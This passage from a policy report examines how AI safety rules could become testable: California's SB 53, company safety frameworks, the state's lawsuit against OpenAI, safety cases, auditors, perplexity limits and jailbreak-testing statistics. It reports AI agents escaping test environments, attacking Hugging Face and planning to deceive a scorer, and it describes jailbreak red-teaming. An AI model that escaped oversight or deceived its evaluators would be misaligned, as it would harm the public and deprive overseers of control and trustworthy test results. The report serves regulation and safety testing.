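A court could also find that this kind of law violates the Constitution. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj warns that others could use the same arguments against future transparency laws. SB 53 looks somewhat less vulnerable to the trade-secret argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets, but it relies just as heavily on compulsory publication.

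### What federal guidance offers

A company that has to explain its use of national standards would probably start with the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers every kind of AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (find out what could go wrong), measure (test for it) and manage (act on the results). Under these functions, it lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as determining and documenting how much risk it will tolerate, and demonstrating that the system's remaining risk stays within that tolerance. NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance.

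The generative AI profile, which NIST added in July 2024, is more specific. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, such as false statements and help with weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. For example, it recommends that developers set minimum performance thresholds and check them before approving a release, but it does not supply the thresholds.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first published a longer profile for developers of general-purpose models in 2023. It keeps NIST's four functions but identifies the most urgent steps, including red teaming and setting limits for unacceptable risk. This makes it the most useful of the three for a company writing an SB 53 framework, though the developer again has to decide what those limits are.

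NIST has also tried to speed up the standards bodies. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which its staff write with public comments and then offer to a standards committee as a starting point. The first topics included how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets. The early outlines were about how to plan and record tests rather than what result is good enough. A zero draft can save the months a committee would spend on a first text, but not the time its members need to reach agreement, which was one of the main problems in the EU's JTC 21.

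A company could follow all this guidance faithfully, and California would still have no federal figure against which to judge its framework.

### What twelve companies promised

METR compared the published frameworks of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), shortly before SB 53 took effect.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
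| Oversight of how the company follows its framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company had a process for revising its promises, but only seven had committed to testing that would reveal everything a model can do, and thresholds offer little protection without such testing.

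The thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "material". On biological weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon asked whether it gives non-experts material help beyond other public research or tools. The two tests could produce different answers for the same model because OpenAI's baseline stays fixed, while Amazon's can rise as public tools improve. A series of small advances might therefore never cross Amazon's threshold, even if the total increase in danger was large.

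Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. Anthropic had not yet set a threshold for cyberattacks because it thought the right level was unclear. Both positions are reasonable, but they give an enforcer little to check.

xAI gave actual numbers. To release a model, it required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, nearly the same as the 95% refusal rate in China's standard. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. An outsider can check that figure easily, but passing it is hardly reassuring.

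### Two disputes over OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its own safety framework. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with that rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

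OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. The state would therefore have had to interpret OpenAI's wording and then decide whether the model met a condition that OpenAI could not measure directly.

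The second dispute is more straightforward. In May, OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law, promising to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed both under an older internal framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was confident that it had complied.

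If the framework promises a tier and the company does not publish one, a court can see the discrepancy without an AI expert. But neither dispute had led to a publicly known penalty by early December.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

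The state mainly accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and endangering it. It alleges that OpenAI publicly claimed to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper monitoring, to test models it knew were dangerous. In Bonta's view, this made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

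The complaint also includes a new claim that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of that figure depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

These are allegations, and at least one detail is in doubt. OpenAI learned of its loss of control days late, but accounts differ on how. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its published account, OpenAI credits an alert on its own network.

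Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with the attorney general.

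OpenAI cannot defend itself simply by showing that it complied with SB 53, because the law's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

### How a court could judge the safeguards

The deception claim needs no technical standard, because the court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The outcome will depend partly on how specific OpenAI's statements were, since a vague promise of robust monitoring is hard to prove false.

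The nuisance claim is harder, because it depends on whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. American judges have a well-known way of thinking about a similar question in negligence cases, where a precaution is required if

*B < P × L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose that live monitoring of a risky test costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million break-in from 5% to 1%. A careful company would pay for it, because it prevents an expected loss of $400,000. If it lowers the chance only from 2% to 1%, the expected loss it prevents is $100,000, which is less than the monitoring costs. The answer depends on a probability that nobody has measured for these models. An agreed standard would spare the court much of this calculation by describing what careful testers do.

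Without one, the court can look at OpenAI's internal policies, which show what it considered necessary, and the warnings it received from May onwards, which help to show what it could have foreseen. The monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere may be the best evidence that a precaution was feasible. The improvements it made after the attack will probably count for less, because California's rules of evidence generally bar using later repairs to prove fault.

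Agents also escaped from Anthropic's tests, which supports Pusateri's point that the problem was common. But a court can still find that an entire industry was careless. In a 1932 case, American judges held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had radios at the time.

To show that a product's design is defective, plaintiffs usually point to a safer alternative. This is difficult with a language model because, as the National Law Review explains, nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. California may avoid this problem because it does not have to explain why the agents attacked. It can focus on the test environment and the monitoring, which engineers designed and could have designed differently.

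If the state wins, the judge will have to write an order specific enough for OpenAI to follow. "Use adequate safeguards" would be too vague. The order might require live monitoring or set a time limit for stopping a test after an alert. That would be a binding technical requirement, but it would apply only to OpenAI, and the judge would have written it without a standards committee's expertise.

### Whether companies should write their own rules

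The strongest argument for California's approach is speed. A company can add a rule about agents to its framework within weeks of an incident, while the EU took more than three years to get one harmonised standard. Lawmakers also don't have to choose methods that may soon be out of date.

The approach also produces evidence. The Midas Project could spot the missing risk tiers because OpenAI had to publish its promises. Researchers can compare frameworks and see which ideas several companies have adopted, which is useful groundwork for a standard. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, though there may be few because the definition of an incident is narrow.

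The main objection is that companies choose their own commitments, and the law gives them a reason to promise little. OpenAI exposed itself to a penalty by promising numbered tiers. A competitor that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would not have faced that risk. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to remove every commitment that an outsider could check. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor, since a company mainly has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

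Customers, employees and the press may push companies in the other direction, and the threat of a nuisance claim gives them some reason to do more than SB 53 requires. But such a claim usually comes after something has gone wrong. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring thresholds to be measurable, as the EU's code already does. Companies that have signed the code's safety chapter have to write such thresholds anyway, so publishing them in California would add little to their burden.

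## Proposals for standards that can be tested and updated

Even if California required measurable thresholds, companies would still need measurements that a second laboratory could repeat. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai of Sapienza University of Rome explain why AI measurements are hard to repeat and how European standards could make them repeatable.

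### Four obstacles to a repeatable test

A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Testers can suppress this by fixing the random numbers, the hardware and the software versions. But customers use the model on busy shared servers, so it may not behave for them as it did in the tests.

A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, much of which comes from third parties or poorly documented public sources. Requiring full control of the data would block legitimate products, but a standard that left data out would miss the cause of many failures. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring more control where a failure would do more harm.

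The tests are immature. Models can often score well on benchmarks by relying on superficial patterns, and a small change in the questions can lower their scores sharply. A generative model may also behave badly only in a particular conversation or with a particular tool. Finding such behaviour takes a family of related tests, and these are difficult to specify precisely enough for independent laboratories to get similar results.

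Providers update their models often, so the results of tests at launch soon go out of date, but repeating every test after every update can cost too much. A standard therefore has to specify what the provider should monitor continuously, what it should test at intervals, and which changes require a full reassessment.

### One method with different pass marks

Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for all AI systems, supplemented by sector profiles. The general standards would specify how to analyse hazards, which tests to run, what to log and how to present the results. The sector profiles would add numerical thresholds. For example, a hospital triage profile could set the minimum share of urgent cases that a system must catch, and a railway profile could use the same family of tests with different thresholds.

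They also redefine reproducibility to mean that the measured properties stay stable when laboratories vary the test conditions in a controlled way. Two laboratories need not get identical words from a model. Each would first measure a baseline with all conditions fixed, then repeat the test in conditions closer to real use and report how much the result changed.

Suppose one laboratory finds that a triage system misses 3.0% of 1,000 urgent cases, and another finds that it misses 4.1% of a different 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

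*√(0.030 × 0.970 / 1,000 + 0.041 × 0.959 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008*

or 0.8 percentage points. Chance could easily explain a difference of 1.1 points, so the two results are consistent. With 10,000 cases each, the standard error would be under 0.3 points, and the same difference would suggest that the laboratories had not run the same test. A standard has to fix the sample size as well as the tolerated difference.

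The general part of this scheme looks feasible, since the only harmonised standard under the AI Act so far covers process. In the sector part, whoever writes the profiles must make the hardest decision, which is how much harm to tolerate. Medical authorities already set numerical limits for diagnostic tests, but a general chatbot belongs to no sector. A profile could instead cover a danger, such as help with cyberattacks, much as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards does.

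Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, with more users at each stage and monitoring for early signs of harm. This should work for frequent, small harms but would do little against a rare catastrophe, which the early stages would probably not reveal.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that it will not help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer would divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence for each. One might be that the model refuses such requests, and another that filters catch most of those it doesn't refuse. Bisconti and Galisai, who call this an assurance case, want the provider to state the remaining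 risk and update the case whenever it retrains the model.

Safety cases suit AI because no single test can establish that a model is safe. An assessor can find the claim the conclusion depends on and challenge it. METR did roughly this with Anthropic's risk report, accepting that the models' capabilities were limited but finding much of the other evidence inadequate.

Breaking an argument into claims also exposes how fragile it is. If the conclusion needs eight claims to be true, and each is 95% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all eight hold is

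*0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66*

Three layers of safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. But a disguised request that gets past a model may well get past a filter trained on similar text, so an assessor should ask for evidence of independence before accepting that figure.

Safety cases can be unreliable because the people who write them usually want a particular conclusion. A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that work on the safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026)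 think a promise to write a viable safety case for AI is easier to game than a limit based on a concrete number.

The best protection is a sceptical outside reviewer with access to the evidence. A standard could require the developer to state in advance which result would refute each claim, and to give the reviewer the underlying data. METR's reviews suggest that such reviewers find real weaknesses. However, Anthropic could veto METR's review of misalignment risk, which a standard should not allow. Assessors would also need a common template, and Bisconti and Galisai expect that developing one will take repeated trials across many products and sectors.

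### A fixed duty with a changing annex

Legislators could write a short, stable duty into the statute, requiring that safeguards resist misuse, and put the technical detail in an annex that a specialist body revises every few months. The annex would list current attacks, test methods and pass marks. NIST's zero drafts could supply first versions of some entries.

Anti-doping rules in sport work this way. The World Anti-Doping Code changes about every six years, but the World Anti-Doping Agency updates its list of banned substances at least once a year, normally with about three months' notice. For many types of drug, the ban also covers substances with a similar structure or effect, so a chemist cannot get around it by slightly altering a molecule. An annex of jailbreaks would need a similar rule to cover variants.

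A short cycle would mainly narrow the standards gap. EN 18286 took 349 days to get from its public enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. UK AISI puts the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at "a few months". If that means four months, the length grows about sevenfold in 349 days and nearly threefold in six months, so even an annex updated twice a year would need an emergency procedure.

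A small body of experts could use the annex to change what the law requires without a vote, and a product built to meet one edition might fail the next. OpenAI at least accepts some of that uncertainty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asks for mandatory national rules that can evolve with the technology and says harmonising state laws should not freeze their requirements.

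Legislators could limit the body's power by setting a range for each pass mark, requiring a minimum notice period and keeping a veto. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission may already amend the computing threshold for the most advanced models through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

The body could list only methods that exist. No method can yet rule out misalignment in a model that recognises tests, so the body would have to leave that entry blank, which would be more honest than listing a test that most models pass.

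### Auditors approved by the state

California has begun to set up a market for independent assessors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and transparency, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must be ready by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers. Illinois went further in July by requiring an independent audit of major frontier developers every year.

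State-approved auditors could check what outsiders cannot see. The Midas Project noticed that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's publications, but it could not tell whether the company's monitors were running during a test. An approved auditor with access to the logs could find out. The state could also withdraw its approval from an auditor that does careless work.

But auditors need a standard to audit against, and the Californian scheme looks weak here. Xinhua describes a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under SB 53, a company's main legal duty is to follow a framework it wrote itself, so an auditor might only confirm that the company had followed a weak framework. The version of SB 813 that the California State Assembly analysed also covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard", and would have created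 a commission on AI standards and safety. The enacted text is only 1,669 words long, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026), so the state will probably have to settle much of the detail later.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Companies could then face auditors with different expectations in each state. OpenAI supported the bills but shares part of this concern. Lehane would prefer Congress to require the assessments, so that one set of rules governs assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

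Waiting for finished standards also slows progress, because auditors learn which methods work by using them. METR had to develop its method for reviewing risk reports as it went along, and later reviewers can now copy it. An early audit could at least establish whether a company's statements about its safeguards are true.

The greater danger is that an audit protects the company more than the public. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of the bill before it passed, certification might have shielded developers from liability in civil cases. Press accounts of the enacted law don't mention this shield. If certification did shield developers, they would look for the most lenient auditor, and auditors who depended on their fees would have a reason to be lenient. A shield would make sense only after the state had a demanding standard for auditors to apply.

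### Models trained to follow standards

Technical standards are largely sets of instructions, which language models are fairly good at following. *Standardizing Intelligence* (Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) therefore proposes that developers align models directly with written standards, so that a model can produce compliant work or check someone else's work for compliance.

Their framework grades both sides of the match. It rates 34 standards by how much error each tolerates and how serious a breach would be. A style guide for computer code ranks low, and American rules on the privacy of health records rank high. It places 15 models on four levels:

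- **Baseline** models have learned to follow general instructions.
- **Specialized** models have had further training on material from one field.
- **Advanced** models match human experts at complying with a standard and can justify their decisions.
- **Adaptive** models would do this across many fields, and none qualified.

A hospital or bank could use the two scales to decide which models it can safely trust with which standards. The main benefit would be cheaper compliance, especially for small companies that cannot afford a team of lawyers and engineers. Imperial and colleagues cite research with the accountancy firm PwC Germany in which GPT-4 was effective at checking passages of financial reports against accounting standards, but the researchers wanted it to be much more robust before anyone relied on it.

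*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes an example of training models on written principles. Over about a year, seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law looked for faults in models' answers, prepared better answers, and recorded which of several answers they preferred. Researchers then used this material to train models. The trained models showed no broad loss of general ability in Arabic and English tests, so training on a demanding set of principles need not make a model less useful. But a year of expert work would be far too slow for an annex that changes every six months. A developer could instead give the model the current text with each task, which requires no retraining but depends on the model interpreting the text correctly.

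The grades are weak evidence of how well models comply. Imperial and colleagues assigned them from published documents. Only OpenAI's o1 and o3 reached the Advanced level, based on OpenAI's own study of training models to reason about its safety rules. DeepSeek-R1 stayed at Baseline until someone published evidence for a higher grade. The grades therefore depend partly on what companies choose to publish, and they date from early 2025, several generations of models ago.

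A model may also know a rule and still break it. OpenAI's agents had read the paper describing their hacking test before they attacked Hugging Face, and they used what they learned to plan how to deceive the scorer. A model trained on a safety standard might learn what the assessor looks for. This matters less where a person can easily check the result, as with a textbook written for a given reading level. For safety standards, the developer could train the model on the requirements while the assessor keeps the test questions secret. A separate system should do the checking.

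### Tying capability limits to safeguards

All these proposals involve assessing safeguards while the models they protect keep improving. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026 that improvements to the models should sometimes wait for safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that they had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

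Shared limits would reduce the competitive pressure that discourages caution. When an agent escaped from a closed training environment in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, and it says that this hurt it competitively. If every developer had to pause at the same point, a careful one would lose less by doing so.

OpenAI's proposed yardstick is perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. Here it applies after pretraining, the first stage of training. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

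*loss = −(sum of ln p) / N*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree to stay above or at. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and developers have tracked it for years.

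Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

First, loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics and programming and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

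Kaplan also argues that a developer could make the figure worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter "Z" no chance of appearing has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such a model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was meant to worsen the figure.

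The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Nobody had proposed using perplexity as the only yardstick, which the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 rules out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had already named the neglect of later training as a problem. He also warned that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, that it has no direct link to tests that would guide a decision, and that its lowest possible value is unknown. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it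 speeds up AI research. The two scientists therefore disagree less about the principle than about how much to rely on perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues favour even the simple version, if a reasonable third party oversees it. They expect developers and auditors to notice the worst gaming and improve the rule over time. They are more concerned about an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better training methods while the limit is in force, and a company that leaves the agreement, or a thief, could then use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues would also limit work on those methods, though that limit would be much harder to verify than a score.

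The other half of the proposal, which would require a developer to show "sufficient" safeguards, has received less attention, although more depends on it. Nobody has measured how well people can monitor a model. UK AISI found in December that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so developing a measure cannot wait until a threshold is near. According to Constantin, OpenAI's post also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the text as it stands, though OpenAI presents it as a starting point.

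### Turning "resist misuse" into a testable clause

A first version of a test for the duty "safeguards must resist misuse" might require 300 independent attempts to get help with a forbidden task, all of which must fail. If they do, testers can be 95% confident, as with FAR.AI's failed jailbreaks, that the true success rate is at most about 1%, because a 1% success rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

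That is less reassuring than it looks. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

The clause should therefore start with the attacker. If someone who makes *k* attempts should have no more than a 5% chance of success, the number of clean attempts that the testers need is

*n = k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58 × k*

For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means about 5,840. If the provider reliably bans accounts after ten attempts and keeps banned users from returning, about 584 are enough. A weak filter with good account monitoring could therefore pass where the filter alone would fail, so the clause has to cover both the filter and the monitoring.

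The number of attempts needed also depends on how accurately they are graded. FAR.AI's grading software missed nearly a quarter of the real successes. With a grader like that, the testers would need about a third more attempts to reach the same confidence.

A rule that allows no successful attempts will also fail many good systems. In the test with 584 attempts, the limit is a success rate of about 0.5%. A system with half that rate would fail about three times in four. Allowing up to three successes in about 1,520 attempts gives the same 95% confidence, and the system with half the rate would then pass nearly half the time. The provider would still have to fix any weaknesses the testers found.

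This arithmetic applies to attackers who try things at random. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the attempts are not independent, and a jailbreak that works once can spread to thousands of people. The clause needs a second test for such attackers that limits time and money instead of the number of attempts. The watermark certificate that Delbianco and colleagues propose likewise specifies the conditions under which its results hold. The entries below are illustrations, not recommended values.

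| Part of the clause | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | Random attacks from a published catalogue, then two specialists who adapt to the model | The provider tests only against novices |
| Budget | Ten attempts per account for the first test; 40 hours and $5,000 of computing for the second | The provider stops just before the safeguards break |
| Success | Usable help with a listed task, as judged by a grader whose errors are known | Tester and provider disagree about what counts |
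| Harmless requests | The system may refuse no more than 5% | A chatbot passes by refusing everything |
| Retest date | Every three months, and after any change to the model or its filters | An old result covers a new product |
| Response to failure | Restrict the affected function within 24 hours, fix it, and repeat the test with variants of the attack | A known jailbreak keeps working |

The system that UK AISI's expert broke in seven hours would have failed to meet the 40-hour limit. A regulator that wanted an achievable requirement might start with a lower figure and raise it in later editions of an annex. Engineers can estimate what a given figure would cost to meet, but legislators should decide whether a 5% chance of success is tolerable. They could reasonably require a far lower chance for help with a biological weapon than for help with a minor fraud.

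Open-weight models need a different clause, because account bans and the last row of the table cannot apply to downloaded copies. Testers would have to be allowed to fine-tune the model before release, and the testing budget should reflect what an attacker could spend over the years the weights remain available.
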